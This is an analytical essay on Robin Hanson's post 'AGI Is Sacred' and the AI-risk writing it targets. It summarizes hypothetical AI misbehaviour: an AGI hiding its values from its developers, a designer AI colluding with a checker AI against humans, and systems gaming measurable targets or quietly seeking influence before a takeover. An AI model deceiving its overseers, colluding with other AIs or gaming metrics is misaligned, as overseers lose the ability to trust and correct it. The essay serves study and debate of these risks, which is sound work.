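# Robin Hanson's "AGI Is Sacred": the argument that AI-risk thinking idealizes AGI

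## Hanson's theory of the sacred and the evidence for it

*AGI Is Sacred* is a blog post by the economist Robin Hanson, probably from August or September 2022, about how people imagine advanced artificial intelligence. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a system that can do roughly all the mental work humans can. AI risk is the possibility that advanced AI could escape human control and cause a catastrophe. Hanson complains that people discussing this risk tend to picture AGI much as believers picture a holy thing, as unified, perfect, unchanging and quite separate from ordinary machines.

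Hanson teaches economics at George Mason University and specializes in prediction markets, in which people bet on future events and the prices serve as forecasts. His doubts about AI risk are older than his theory of the sacred. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, an interview from September 2019, he already thought it was too early to put a lot of effort into the problem, because people would know more about it later and the resources had other uses in the meantime. Hanson has spent much of his career proposing institutional reforms, often ones that involve money, and was frustrated that people kept telling him the sacred ruled them out. This led him to study the sacred, as he explained in Minds Almost Meeting's *The Sacred. with Arnold Brooks*, a November 2022 episode of the podcast he hosts with the philosopher Agnes Callard. In a talk called *Deflecting the Sacred*, he gives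 democracy, family and religion as examples of things that are hard to change because people treat them as sacred. He applied the theory to AI later.

### The correlates and the seven themes

Hanson uses "sacred" for anything that a group values highly, sets apart and idealizes, whether or not it is religious. In a poll about sixteen areas of life that he reports in *Beware Sacred Cows*, religion came only fifth, behind family and friends, sex and birth, nature, and education.

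He began with a list and looked for a theory afterwards. The list collects what he calls correlates of the sacred: beliefs, feelings and behaviours that tend to go with treating something as sacred. An early version had 45 entries and a later blog post had 62. Hanson (2023), in *We See The Sacred From Afar, To See It The Same*, a paper in the journal Seeds of Science, reached 68. *Sacred values of future AIs*, an essay on the forum LessWrong that extends the theory to AI systems, gives the seven themes into which he sorts them:

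1. People value the sacred. It strikes them as large, powerful and lasting, and they give it priority over other things.
2. They show that they value it, through emotions such as awe and through costly acts of commitment.
3. Groups bind together by sharing a view of it, which they learn and affirm in rituals and stories.
4. People set it apart. They do not mix it with ordinary things, trade it for them or put a money price on it.
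5. They idealize it, as simpler, purer and longer-lasting than other things, and as free of conflict with whatever else is sacred.
6. They feel and intuit it rather than calculate. They want it for itself and resist measuring progress towards it.
7. Concrete things become sacred by contact with the abstract, as happens with relics, special places and holy days.

These are tendencies, and Hanson does not require a sacred thing to show all of them. He treats sacredness as a matter of degree. An earlier version of the scheme had a separate theme for "priests", the experts in a sacred area (usually doctors, in his examples), whom people trust to act for the general good and mostly let govern themselves.

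Everything later in the argument depends on this list, which has weaker support than the number 68 suggests. The paper accurately calls the entries "reported" correlates, since Hanson set out to gather what people say goes along with the sacred. At least one entry, that sacred things are either more homogeneous or more unique, "whichever is better", would be very hard to disprove. In a LessWrong discussion of the early list, titled *Robin Hanson on explaining the sacred*, one reader thought that each claim was plausibly wrong, and many of them independently so. The refusal to make trades has better support because psychologists have studied it in its own right. Hanson's paper cites Philip Tetlock's 2003 review of "taboo cognitions" and work by Gregory Berns and colleagues on how the brain represents sacred values.

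### Durkheim and the binding of groups

Hanson's explanation of the list starts from the French sociologist Émile Durkheim, who defined religion in *The Elementary Forms of Religious Life* (1912) as beliefs and practices about sacred things, "things set apart and forbidden", which unite the people who hold them into one moral community. The wording echoes the idea of taboo. *Temptation, Tradition, and Taboo* (2010) quotes an earlier remark by Durkheim that the Roman notion of *sacer* is very hard to understand without the Polynesian notion of taboo. Hanson takes from Durkheim the claim that people treat things as sacred mainly because a shared view of them holds the group together.

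Three of the themes follow almost directly from Durkheim's account. For a value to unite a group, it must be important, and the members must share it and show one another that they hold it. *Sacred values of future AIs* treats the other four themes (setting apart, idealizing, feeling over calculation, and contact) as a gap in Durkheim's account that Hanson fills.

That division is slightly too simple. Durkheim's definition already includes setting the sacred apart, though it does not explain why people do so. Hanson himself once used group-binding alone, without a theory of distance, to explain most of the pattern. In *Beware Sacred Cows* he reasoned that a group can strengthen commitment to a shared value by idealizing it and by discouraging people from calculating about it. The group still needs its members to calculate about other things, he argued, so it draws a sharp line around the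 sacred and discourages calculation only there.

### Seeing the sacred from afar

The second half of the theory comes from experimental psychology. Construal level theory, which Nira Liberman and Yaacov Trope set out in the late 1990s, holds that people think more abstractly about things that seem distant in time, space, social relation or likelihood. For example, people think of a holiday next year as sunshine and rest, but the day before they leave, they think about passports and the bus to the airport. Hanson has long called the concrete style "near" and the abstract style "far". In a November 2008 post, included in Arjun Panickssery's collection of his posts, *Our Thinking*, he warned that thinking about the distant future in far mode makes people too confident in theories and too ready to expect a global conflict with a united enemy.

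The post that connects this to the sacred is dated 27 August 2022 in the same collection. Hanson starts from the premise that attention is limited, so it makes sense to study closely the few things that are near and matter, and to spend little effort on the rest. People can save effort by following intuition, taking an expert's word without asking about the expert's incentives, assuming that their general principles never conflict, or reducing a scale with many grades to yes or no. Hanson noticed that people treat the sacred in all these ways. Idealization also fits, because ignoring a thing's details means ignoring most of its defects.

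People say sacred things matter most, so by this logic they should look at them closely. Hanson explains why they don't by the role of the sacred in uniting a group. If two members stand at different distances from something they both value, the closer one sees particulars and makes practical judgements, while the other sees a general good. They will often disagree about what to do, which makes it hard to unite around that value. The distant member cannot easily acquire the close view, but the closer one can learn to take the distant view. So, on this account, humans acquired a habit of viewing sacred things as if from afar, even when they are near, in order to see them the same way as everybody else.

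In that post, Hanson also considered the explanation that brains may have difficulty storing a value in more than one form, and may store the most important values abstractly because people mostly apply them from a distance. He preferred the explanation about groups. He later took up a suggestion by Arnold Brooks, a philosopher at the University of Chicago, that the same habit keeps a single person's commitments steady over time. For example, a student who sees education as sacred does not reconsider whether to finish a degree at every dull lecture.

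This account explains the theme of contact least directly. Perhaps people need relics and holidays to come into contact with an abstraction that they all view from afar. Hanson's paper claims only that the two hypotheses plausibly explain most of the correlates.

### Medicine as the worked example

Hanson's standard example is medicine in the United States. A patient deciding about a treatment considers the side effects, the inconvenience and the odds. A friend, or an employer who pays for the insurance, considers little more than the idea that sick people ought to get care. If each judged in their natural way, they could easily disagree about what the patient should have. But when both look from a distance, they agree that medicine is good and that the patient should get it.

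Hanson attributes several attitudes toward medicine to that shared distance. Ordinary people trust doctors without looking into their incentives or track records. They reduce the many dimensions of health to one, or to being alive or dead. Treatments lie along a range of cost-effectiveness, but people prefer to sort them into good and bad, and feel that everyone should get the good ones whatever they cost. They also want a clear border around medicine, so they have trouble classifying things like fresh food or talking therapy.

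Hanson expects errors because quick, crude judgement suits questions where little depends on the answer, and in medicine a great deal does. Nobody is checking which treatments work, which are worth their price or when to stop. The United States spends 18% of its GDP on medicine, but Hanson puts the health benefit of the marginal spending near zero, citing trials in which people randomly given more medicine ended up no healthier. He is not claiming that medicine as a whole is useless. In his summary, people do more of what they hold sacred and get less of it per unit of effort. He argues that they tolerate the waste because the group values agreement more than results, and he points out that nations, firms and families buy most medicine for other people, as a sign of loyalty.

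The medical example illustrates the theory better than it supports it. Patients also defer to doctors because doctors know more, and insurance hides prices from the people who would otherwise weigh them. Either would produce some of the same waste even if nobody treated medicine as sacred. On the podcast, Callard objected that people who revere something may be trying to show it respect rather than get as much of it as possible, in which case it is odd to call them inefficient. Hanson replied with the example of the environment, where people rush to help a cute animal without counting how many others they could have saved. But he partly conceded the point by agreeing that they want to show respect "without necessarily" getting more.

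It is also not settled that treating things as sacred does net harm. A commenter under *Sacred values of future AIs* argued that good work in art and research, and probably in education and healthcare, mostly happens because people are devoted to it in this way. Even if devotion makes the work less efficient, the commenter argued, there would be much less of it otherwise. The essay's author disagreed, arguing that a society that valued democracy without sacralizing it would treat protecting it as an engineering problem and do it better. Hanson allows that the gain in cohesion may outweigh the harm, but he claims that the harm is real and that people will have predictable blind spots about what they hold sacred. He makes an exception for cases where the extreme beliefs happen to be reasonable, and recommends mathematics to anyone who wants something safe to revere.

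### Does distance make people think abstractly?

In the podcast, Hanson said construal level theory had "very robust experimental results". He had some grounds for this, since a 2015 meta-analysis by Soderberg and colleagues had found a medium-sized effect across the published experiments. But independent replications were rare, and the results of the few that existed by 2022 were already mixed.

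The largest test of construal level theory so far, *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* by Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, appeared in April 2026. It used data from 11,775 people in 78 laboratories across 27 countries and regions. Each participant read a list of everyday activities and chose between a concrete and an abstract description of each. For locking a door, the concrete choice was "putting a key in the lock" and the abstract one was "securing the house". One group imagined the activities as near and another as distant, and the theory predicts more abstract choices in the distant group. The researchers repeated two well-known experiments, on distance in time and space, and modelled two new ones on them, for social distance and likelihood. The effect size *d* below is the difference between the two groups' averages in standard deviations. A *d* of 0.2 is conventionally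 considered small, and a positive *d* means the distant group made more abstract choices, as the theory predicts.

| Kind of distance | Near and distant versions | Original *d* | New *d* (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Tomorrow; next year | 0.92 | 0.08 (0.003 to 0.16) |
| Space | A home in one's own city; in a distant city | 0.55 | 0.04 (−0.03 to 0.11) |
| Social relation | A person like oneself; a person unlike oneself | no direct original | −0.27 (−0.34 to −0.19) |
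| Likelihood | A move with a 95% chance of happening; with a 5% chance | no direct original | 0.03 (−0.05 to 0.11) |

Only the effect of time was in the predicted direction with an interval that excluded zero, and it added about a third of an abstract choice out of nineteen. The original experiment on time had 32 participants. The reversed result for social distance turned out to be an artefact, because people find the abstract descriptions more flattering and choose flattering descriptions for those who resemble them. When Calderon and colleagues adjusted for this, the effect fell to 0.006.

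A smaller project supports the same conclusion. *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025), a conference presentation, reports that 19 of 20 published studies failed to replicate when rerun with samples two and a half times the original size.

Defenders of the theory replied in the journal that published the multilab study. *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal* attributes that study's results to inattentive participants, people who did not take it in their native language, translations that lost the intent of the materials, and manipulations of distance that were weak or confusing, or that also changed how pleasant the options sounded. It also reports a reanalysis of part of the data and a new replication, both of which show an effect of temporal distance.

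The data support some of these complaints more than others. About 17% of participants failed a comprehension question, but excluding them barely changed the estimates, although the interval for time then just included zero. Effects did not differ detectably by country or language, so bad translation probably does not explain the results, though this does not show how non-native speakers fared. Participants rated the distant versions of the manipulations as much more distant than the near ones, by between 0.98 and 1.98 standard deviations. The commentary reasonably objects that these ratings did not check the actual manipulations, because each participant rated a reworded version from an experiment they had not taken part in. The measure is also narrow, covering only the difference between why and how someone does something. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Psychological Theories*, a second commentary,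 also raises limits of design and measurement. Still, in a pretest, telling people to think abstractly had a strong effect on their answers to the same questionnaire (*d* = 1.42), so it can detect abstraction.

The two sides disagree least about distance in time, where both find an effect but dispute its size. For the other three distances, the multilab results show very little effect, and faults in one project's materials can't easily explain the audit's findings. Distance may well make people think more abstractly under some conditions, but it does not look like the general and powerful mechanism Hanson took it to be in 2022.

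### What the failed replications do to the theory

This damages one step of Hanson's argument. The patient and the friend need a shared distant view only if distance would otherwise make them think in different styles. If distance has little effect on how they think, there is little problem for the sacred to solve. (The social-distance experiment is the closest to this case, but it compared similar with dissimilar people, not oneself with someone else.) The step can be rebuilt with less psychology, because the patient and the friend differ in what they know and what they stand to lose, whatever their styles of thinking, and a group whose members all ignore such particulars will agree more easily. But this version loses the idea that the mind has a ready-made far mode for the group to use, and therefore the neat explanation of why idealizing, trusting experts and thinking in yes or no should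 occur together.

None of the experiments tested sacredness. Participants answered questions about locking doors and painting rooms, and no experiment compared things they revere with things they do not. The experiments also did not test Durkheim's half of the theory or Hanson's earlier argument that idealization follows from group-binding.

Two weeks after the August post, Hanson added a note that other dual-process theories, which distinguish fast, intuitive thinking from slow, deliberate thinking, give similar predictions. They would explain why people feel rather than calculate about sacred things, and perhaps why they draw sharp categories. It is less clear why fast thinking would make a thing seem purer or longer-lasting, which distance explains rather well. If another theory fits the correlates about as well, their match with construal level theory is not strong evidence for choosing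 it, especially since Hanson had collected the correlates before he looked for a theory to fit them. The MIT Press Reader's *Why Sacred Values Are Dangerous* offers a simpler explanation for the refusal to trade, attributing the power of such values to the relief of not having to make trade-offs, often the hardest part of a decision.

The loss matters less to the argument about AI than one might expect, because *AGI Is Sacred* makes no use of construal level theory. Its opening paragraphs list the correlates, from idealization to trust in priests, and Hanson then compares that list directly with thirteen features he finds in common pictures of AGI.

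## How the post applies the theory to AGI

Between the list of correlates and the thirteen features, Hanson puts a piece of religious history and a forecast of his own. The history is his example of people making a sacred thing more sacred over time. The forecast is his baseline, and he uses it to show in which direction the common picture of AGI departs from past trends. *AGI Is Sacred* is short and informal, but its argument runs roughly as follows:

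1. People expect extreme qualities, such as permanence and purity, of whatever they treat as sacred, and this is usually a bias.
2. Believers did this to God. They replaced many limited gods with one perfect God, and went well beyond their evidence in doing so.
3. Decades ago, people already held the idea of AI fairly sacred.
4. If past trends continue, there will be many specialized AI systems that compete, fit together imperfectly and become obsolete.
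5. People who discuss AI risk commonly picture something else, an AGI with thirteen features that these systems lack.
6. The thirteen features depart from the trend in the direction that sacredness predicts.

Conclusion: people picture AGI this way largely because they are drawn to a more sacred version of AI.

Hanson also doubts that future AI will resemble this idealized picture, and he bases this on the fourth premise, his forecast. He allows that extreme beliefs about a sacred thing can be reasonable, so he needs a separate reason to think that extreme beliefs about AGI are not, and the forecast is the main reason he offers.

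The best clue to the post's date is a comment from someone who organizes an annual AGI conference and takes credit for bringing the term into broad use. The commenter mentions having just finished the fifteenth conference, which ran from 19 to 22 August 2022, according to the web page for AGI Society's *AGI-22* (2022). Readers mostly comment on a blog post within days, so Hanson probably published this one in late August or September, two or three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

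### From many gods to one

Most ancient societies, Hanson writes, had many gods with widely varying abilities and inclinations, and the gods differed from one society to another. People already treated these gods as pretty sacred. Christians and Jews went further. Their scriptures described deeds that suggested a long-lasting, powerful and benevolent God, but believers drew much more extreme conclusions. Christians came to worship a single God who is eternal, all-powerful, all-good and everywhere, and who knows even the future. They believed that this God never changes, has no origin, needs nothing, is spirit and not matter, and never lies.

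Hanson claims that his concept of the sacred predicts the direction of these changes well, "if not always the magnitude". The direction does fit, since many gods became one, their long lives became endless, and their varied characters gave way to a single perfect, unchanging one.

The example is weak evidence, though. Hanson tells the history in two paragraphs without a source, and he already knew the outcome when he said that the concept predicts it. He also leaves out that theologians argued for many of these attributes. Thomas Aquinas, for instance, reasoned in the thirteenth century that the first cause of all change cannot itself change. Perhaps theologians were rationalizing an existing desire for a perfect God, but Hanson would have to show that separately.

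One reader asked for other examples of enthusiasts making their subject more sacred, since a general drive to do so should appear in more than two areas. Hanson replied that war, inquiry, medicine, mathematics and the skies had all become more sacred over history, and that he hoped to write about them. If he is right, the second premise has much broader support than one religious tradition can give it, but he only names the areas in his reply.

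Hanson then applies the same story to AI. He recalls that decades ago people revered the mere idea of machines that could do many human tasks, even if not quite as well as humans, and respected its "priests". He compares this older idea of AI to the ancient gods, and AGI to the Christian God. Others had already said that technologists were making themselves a god, and one commenter thought this was basically the point of Yuval Noah Harari's book *Homo Deus*. Hanson's version is easier to check, because he says which qualities people have added and what he thinks AI would look like without them.

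### The default scenario

Hanson calls his forecast the "default AI scenario", meaning the one that most straightforwardly projects past trends into the future. In this scenario, different organizations build and manage many kinds of AI system, which specialize in many different tasks. Competing organizations control a great many systems of each kind, and these systems are all about equally cost-effective.

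Overall, abilities improve at roughly steady rates, with about as much variation as in the previous seventy years. An individual system gains influence for a time, then declines as it decays and rivals overtake it. Systems work well with some other systems and badly with the rest. Many eventually reach human level on many tasks, at different times for different abilities, and keep improving. Even then, almost all AI activity consists of relatively narrow tasks.

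AI still has large effects in the default scenario. It takes up a growing share of GDP, and economic growth speeds up, perhaps by a very large amount. Hanson gives no figures in the post, but *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a critic's essay, quotes some from a later statement of his views. If past trends continue, Hanson wrote, the world economy will probably enter a transition sometime in the next few centuries. After roughly a decade of transition, the economy might double every few months or faster, compared with every fifteen years now. At one doubling every three months, it would grow sixteenfold in a year. So someone can accept the default scenario and still expect an upheaval. The scenario differs from the picture of AGI mainly in how many systems there are, who controls them and how suddenly they improve.

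Hanson's argument depends partly on the word "default". Once this scenario counts as the natural expectation, every departure from it seems to need a special explanation, such as sacredness. But someone who extrapolated from the growing range of tasks that a single AI system can do would arrive at a different default, and Hanson does not argue for his choice of trends in the post.

### The thirteen features

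Hanson says people idealize AGI compared with the AI of the default scenario, distinguish it sharply from other AI, and associate it with extreme values. He does not say which of the thirteen features matches which correlate of the sacred, though most are easy to pair.

**One integrated kind (features 1 and 2).** Hanson says that few discussions distinguish between types of AGI. They usually assume a single unspecialized type that is at least as good as humans at everything and can apply any combination of its tools to any problem. He contrasts this with words like "economy" and "nation", which name diverse collections. Different organizations run the tools in such a collection, and combining them is often hard because the owners are in conflict, the standards are incompatible or the parts represent information differently. Treating AGI as one integrated kind fits the correlate that sacred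 things are idealized as simple.

**Coherence without conflict (3 and 4).** People usually treat AGI as an ideal decision-maker. They assume that its beliefs are consistent and reflect all the information it has, and that all its actions serve one long-term plan. They also assume that no part of it works against another or struggles for control of the whole, and that it can stay this way forever. Hanson replies that humans fall far short of ideal consistency, and that most organizations and many individuals have internal conflicts. This view of AGI closely matches his account of the sacred, because he names freedom from internal conflict in the post's first sentence as one way people idealize sacred things.

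**Permanence and self-change (5, 6 and 7).** Hanson says that virtually all large software systems "rot". As programmers change them to add features and keep up with changes elsewhere, the systems gradually become harder to modify usefully, until their owners discard them and build new ones from scratch. People assume that an AGI never rots and can stay effective forever, and that it understands itself well enough to improve any of its parts without limit. Hanson says that humans and their organizations can do nothing like this.

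The seventh feature is a values module, a separate part of the AGI that holds its goals. For the module to work as people imagine, the AGI's many other parts, which are complex and opaque, must not contain any hidden tendencies to value things. It must also be possible to freeze the module without reducing the AGI's performance, even in the long run. The AGI could then change everything else about itself and keep the same values forever.

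Constant values and freedom from rot both fit the idea that sacred things do not decay. Unlimited self-change fits less well, because the God in Hanson's model case never changes. It makes more sense as a form of power.

**Perfect cooperation and a single dominant system (8 and 9).** People often assume that AGIs cooperate with each other very well, even perfectly. Some explain this by saying that AGIs can show each other their values modules in read-only form. Hanson points out that this assumes the modules are small, simple and standardized enough for another AGI to understand. Many analyses nevertheless assume that only one AGI exists and that everything else, human or artificial, is vastly inferior to it. Some people even say it is more capable than the rest of the world combined.

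These two assumptions look inconsistent, since a single AGI has no other AGI to cooperate with. According to Hanson, some people connect them by saying that several AGIs would cooperate so well that they would in effect be one. He contrasts this with the default scenario, in which many owners compete using systems of similar quality. The assumptions reflect two correlates of the sacred, the belief that sacred things do not conflict with each other and the sharp line between the sacred and everything else. This is also where the view of AGI most clearly resembles belief in one God.

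**Persuasion and deception (10 and 11).** An AGI can supposedly convince people, organizations and other AIs of almost any claim, even one against their interests, and even if they are wary from the start and have AI advisors. It can also hide its real values from the developers who have watched it since it was a "baby" AI. Hanson notes that this deception apparently works only on humans and their organizations, not on other AGIs.

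This pair of features matches the sacred least well. Both are forms of extreme power, and the immunity of other AGIs sets them apart from everyone else. But the Christian God "never lies nor betrays trust", so an AGI that deceives its makers differs from the model case. AGI also lacks the perfect goodness that Hanson counts among the changes to God. These differences make the comparison with God less complete than it first appears, but Hanson's theory may survive them, since the idealizations at the start of the post concern decay, mess, variety and internal conflict, and an evil being could be free of all four.

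**Sudden arrival and supreme importance (12 and 13).** Many analyses assume what Hanson and others call "foom", a sudden and very fast rise of one AI system from modest to overwhelming ability. This single AGI develops with little warning from much less advanced AIs that had been improving far more slowly, and it does so too fast for people to find and fix its problems by trial and error. In the default scenario, AI improves roughly steadily instead. Sudden arrival separates AGI from ordinary AI in time, much as other features separate them in ability.

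The last feature concerns people's attitudes to AGI. According to Hanson, many see its possible appearance as an event with "overwhelming value leverage, for good or ill", meaning that whoever influences it could make the future enormously better or worse. They regard trying to influence this event as the most important and praiseworthy thing anyone can do, and its priests as the people who most deserve reverence. This matches the correlates about high value and trusted priests. It is also the only one of the thirteen features that describes reverence itself, since the others are beliefs about a machine and a person could hold them without revering anything.

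Hanson directly compares AGI with existing software, people or institutions only for the second to sixth features. For the rest, he mostly states the assumption in a way that makes it sound far-fetched, and relies on the default scenario for the alternative.

### What Hanson claims

Hanson argues that AI-risk thinking idealizes AGI in the ways people idealize sacred things. He says the idealizations follow "pretty naturally" from the concept of the sacred, because he would expect fans of AI who wanted a more sacred version to change it in these directions. He does not go through the features and refute them, and he gives no probability of a catastrophe.

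Hanson is "rather skeptical" that AI systems, even advanced ones in the distant future, will have "this package of extreme idealized features". He can doubt the package without doubting each feature. If each of the thirteen features had an 80% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that all of them were right would be about 5%. The features are not independent, since a system that improves very suddenly is also more likely to end up without rivals, but a person could still find most of them likely and agree with Hanson about the package. He makes a stronger claim when he adds that the default scenario makes more sense to him, because that scenario leaves out nearly all of the features.

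*AGI Is Sacred* offers no survey, quotation or citation to show that people hold these beliefs. Hanson names no writer who accepts any of the thirteen. He indicates how common they are only with words like "usually", "often" and "many analyses", which he applies to the features one at a time. The post does not show that any one person believes all of them.

Some readers objected that Hanson had described something other than AGI. The organizer of the AGI-22 conference wrote that most people there did not think this way and generally expected multiple AGI systems with different strengths and weaknesses. He suggested that the description might better suit superintelligence, meaning a system far more capable than humans at nearly everything. Hanson added a note to the post saying he was listing assumptions commonly made about AGI in discussions of AI risk, "not applying a particular definition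 of AGI". He told the organizer that AGI might be more sacred to the people in those discussions. When another reader asked whom he had in mind, Hanson said he had read the AI safety people most and that they had probably shaped his impressions.

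## Do AI-risk arguments assume such an AGI, and do real systems resemble it?

Hanson said that his impressions came mostly from AI safety writers, so his description can be checked against their public essays. Five of the thirteen features matter most here: a single dominant system, foom, a perfectly coherent mind, a separate values module, and near-perfect cooperation between AGIs. The writer whose views best match his description accepts about three of these and rejects the values module, at least for systems built with current methods. Other writers describe catastrophes that require none of the five.

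### Foom and the single dominant system

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who debated foom with Hanson on the blog *Overcoming Bias* in 2008, is the obvious writer to check. His *AGI Ruin* (2022) lists 43 reasons to expect AGI to be lethal. It came out in June, probably two or three months before Hanson's post.

Hanson describes Yudkowsky's view of foom accurately. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky writes that fast gains in ability "seem likely", and he expects many safety problems to appear at about the same time after such a gain. He bases this on human evolution. Natural selection shaped people to leave descendants, but once human intelligence took off, people invented contraception almost instantly by evolutionary standards. He also argues that engineers cannot proceed by trial and error if the first serious mistake kills everyone, which Hanson lists as part of foom. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, a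 shorter statement of the case, also predicts that AGI will far outperform humans "immediately (or very quickly)". Yudkowsky admits that evolution supplies only one example of the process he fears. That is thin evidence, but he is arguing for foom rather than assuming it.

He does not assume a lone AGI, though. He expects that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. He therefore thinks the first developer would need to use its AGI for a "pivotal act", something drastic enough to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one. His example is burning all the world's GPUs, the chips used to train AI, though he says he does not advocate it. On his account, then, a single AGI is either a brief stage or something people would have to bring about deliberately. Hanson is right that this account assumes a large gap in ability,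 since any one of these systems could defeat the rest of humanity.

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), the best-known book on the subject, comes closer to Hanson's description. Bostrom argues that if the rise to superintelligence is fast, the first project to reach it could well gain a large enough lead to dominate the world. But he also gives a chapter to worlds with many competing superintelligences. *The Polarity Problem*, a draft paper, is mainly about how many systems there would be, which depends partly on how quickly the first power-seeking AGI gains power compared with the delay before the second appears. It suggests that humanity is likely to be safer with several.

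Rivalry is also central to more recent forecasts. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, expects competition between the United States and China to override normal safety considerations. He also thinks that an AGI inside data centres would at first lack the robots and factories it needed to affect the physical world much. The change he forecasts is fast and radical, but it involves at least two powers and a physical bottleneck.

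### Coherence and cooperation

Hanson's critics gave better examples of an idealized mind than he did. He had argued elsewhere that an AI that foomed, or rapidly improved itself, would also need to manage enormous internal coordination problems. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* replies that a superintelligent AI's powers would dwarf that difficulty, but doesn't explain how. *Robin Hanson AI X-Risk Debate*, an opponent's analysis of a later podcast debate with him, imagines a brain with more computing power and better algorithms than all of humanity. In this scenario, new ideas spread through "this giant AI" in under a millisecond as one part communicates with another, and the AI very likely has no culture, since only agents that depend on other agents have any use for one.

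Both pieces respond to Hanson's other arguments about AI and came after *AGI Is Sacred*, so he can't have had them in mind, but they show that he didn't invent the picture. A commenter under the first essay pointed out that it was circular. It kept appealing to a single AI of overwhelming intelligence, but such an AI exists only after a foom, so its intelligence can't explain why its owners failed to notice and control its early growth. Another commenter replied that owners could fail at this even without a superintelligence, because developers had no good measure of a model's dangerous qualities and nothing that would automatically stop a training run when those qualities reached a worrying level.

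Some AI-risk writing also claims that AGIs would cooperate almost perfectly. *AGI Ruin* predicts that twenty superintelligences with different goals would cooperate with each other but not with humanity. In Yudkowsky's example, people use one AI to check another's designs. The designer secretly wants staples and the checker secretly wants paperclips. Even without knowing what the checker wants, the designer can commit itself to sharing half the universe with any checker that lets its designs through. If the checker can verify that commitment by reasoning about the designer's code, it has a motive to approve a design that kills everyone. In Hanson's version, by contrast, AGIs trust each other because they can read each other's values.

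An older proposal is closer to what Hanson describes. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, compared cooperation between two AIs to cooperation between two companies. Companies that trade have to bargain, enforce contracts and deal with hidden information. Merging avoids some of these problems but makes it harder to ensure that people inside the company serve its interests. Dai suggested that merging might be much more attractive to AIs, which could create a third AI to act for both. His 2019 post *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* describes AIs that merge by combining their utility functions, the mathematical descriptions of each one's goals. That requires each AI to have goals in a form that it can extract and combine, which is similar to having a values module.

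Dai used the idea against an earlier essay in which Hanson hoped that humans could live comfortably among far more capable robots, provided the robots used the same law to keep peace with humans as among themselves. Dai replied that AIs able to merge would not need law among themselves, though he said only that this ability "seems likely". The argument also doesn't require AIs to cooperate perfectly. One reader of the podcast debate pointed out that tens of millions of people manage to form a state, so it would be odd to assume that AIs must always work against each other.

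### The values module

*AGI Ruin* contradicts almost all of Hanson's description of the values module. Yudkowsky argues that training an AI on an exact goal does not put an explicit copy of that goal inside it. He says nobody has a general way to give a system particular inner properties or to verify that they are there, and that people can see only "giant inscrutable matrices" inside. Much of his pessimism comes from this, because if an AGI kept its goals in a small, readable part that its makers could freeze, they could check the goals before switching it on, and several of his 43 reasons would be much weaker.

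Hanson could partly reply that Yudkowsky is talking about what humans can do with current methods, and that a far more advanced AI might separate out its own goals and protect them. *AGI Ruin* does describe superintelligences as having utility functions. But Hanson presents the module as a usual assumption, and Yudkowsky, the most prominent pessimist of 2022, thought that developers had no idea how to build one.

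### Catastrophe without a single AGI

Some writers had already rejected the picture as a whole. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, begins *What failure looks like* (2019) with the "stereotyped image" of a powerful, malicious AI that surprises its creators and quickly gains a decisive advantage. He thinks failure will probably not look like that, and describes two other ways it could happen.

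In one of them, AI gets better at whatever people can measure. Police forces, for example, might use it to reduce reported crime, and find that hiding information works better than preventing crime. People correct such failures for a while, but society becomes too complicated for them to follow, and their attempts at reform also aim at what is easy to measure. Human influence fades, with no clear moment when people lose control.

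The other process begins in training, which keeps whatever performs well. A system that seeks influence will perform well because doing so gets it more influence. Such systems stay useful and look harmless until a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack causes some of them to fail. Other automated systems fail in turn, and by then people depend on them too much to recover. Christiano says the danger is the same whether the reasoning happens in one computer or across an economy of interacting agents.

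The systems in his account deceive people about their aims, which is a weaker form of one of Hanson's features. He also concedes that a fast enough takeoff would bring his expectations closer to the stereotype.

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, go further and argue that AI could cause human extinction without reaching human-level or fully general intelligence. They expect any period with one powerful system to be short, because its creators will want to sell copies, rivals will want to reproduce it and outsiders will demand a share of control. But they also provide some of the best evidence for Hanson's view when they say that much of the technical research on catastrophic AI risk had focused on a single human instructing a single AI. They suggest that researchers chose this case partly because it is simpler, and warn that studying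 only this case can be misleading. Researchers can study it without believing that only one AGI will exist, but an outsider could easily assume that they do believe this.

The clearest counterexample is a story in Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). Competing firms sell software that helps managers run companies. Companies that automate more of their decisions overtake the rest, and soon highly automated companies trade mostly with each other. Regulators cannot keep up, and cheap goods make it hard to show that anyone is being harmed. Eventually the companies use up resources that humans need and machines don't, such as drinking water and oxygen. Critch retells the story with engineers automated before managers, and again with banks that adapt, and it ends the same way. Competitive pressure drives the outcome, so correcting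 or shutting down any one AI would not be enough to prevent it. The companies' real objectives are "large and opaque networks of parameters", which is nearly the opposite of a readable values module.

Critch's argument assumes very little beyond Hanson's default scenario, in which many organizations compete and their systems improve over years. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, David Krueger and colleagues, continues in this direction. It argues that steady, incremental improvement in AI could erode human influence over the economy, culture and the state without a sudden takeover.

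Hanson disagrees about where such a world would lead. In the text that *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* answers, he accepts that some AI-run ventures would suffer the equivalent of a coup, but thinks humans as a whole would do fine as long as each venture was only a small part of the world. That is reasonable if the ventures fail separately, but Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness* explains why they might not. Agents that share weaknesses can all fail on the same unusual input, and to their supervisors this looks like several agents independently confirming an answer. The safety of a world with many AIs may therefore depend more on how much they have in common than on how many there are, and *AGI Is Sacred* does not discuss that.

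### What readers of the post objected

The conference organizer who objected that his field expects many different AGIs is almost certainly Ben Goertzel, co-editor of the 2007 book *Artificial General Intelligence*. Another reader of *AGI Is Sacred* developed the organizer's point that the post describes superintelligence. This reader wrote that general intelligence means being able to learn any task, as a child can, so an AGI could be less intelligent than an adult human, or need enormous amounts of hardware to become only moderately smarter than one. A third commenter found that implausible and expected AGI to become superintelligence almost at once, because computers had moved quickly past human level in chess and Go once they reached it. Most of Hanson's complaint would still apply if the post had said "superintelligence" instead of "AGI", because he could still ask why people imagine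 superintelligence as unified and permanent.

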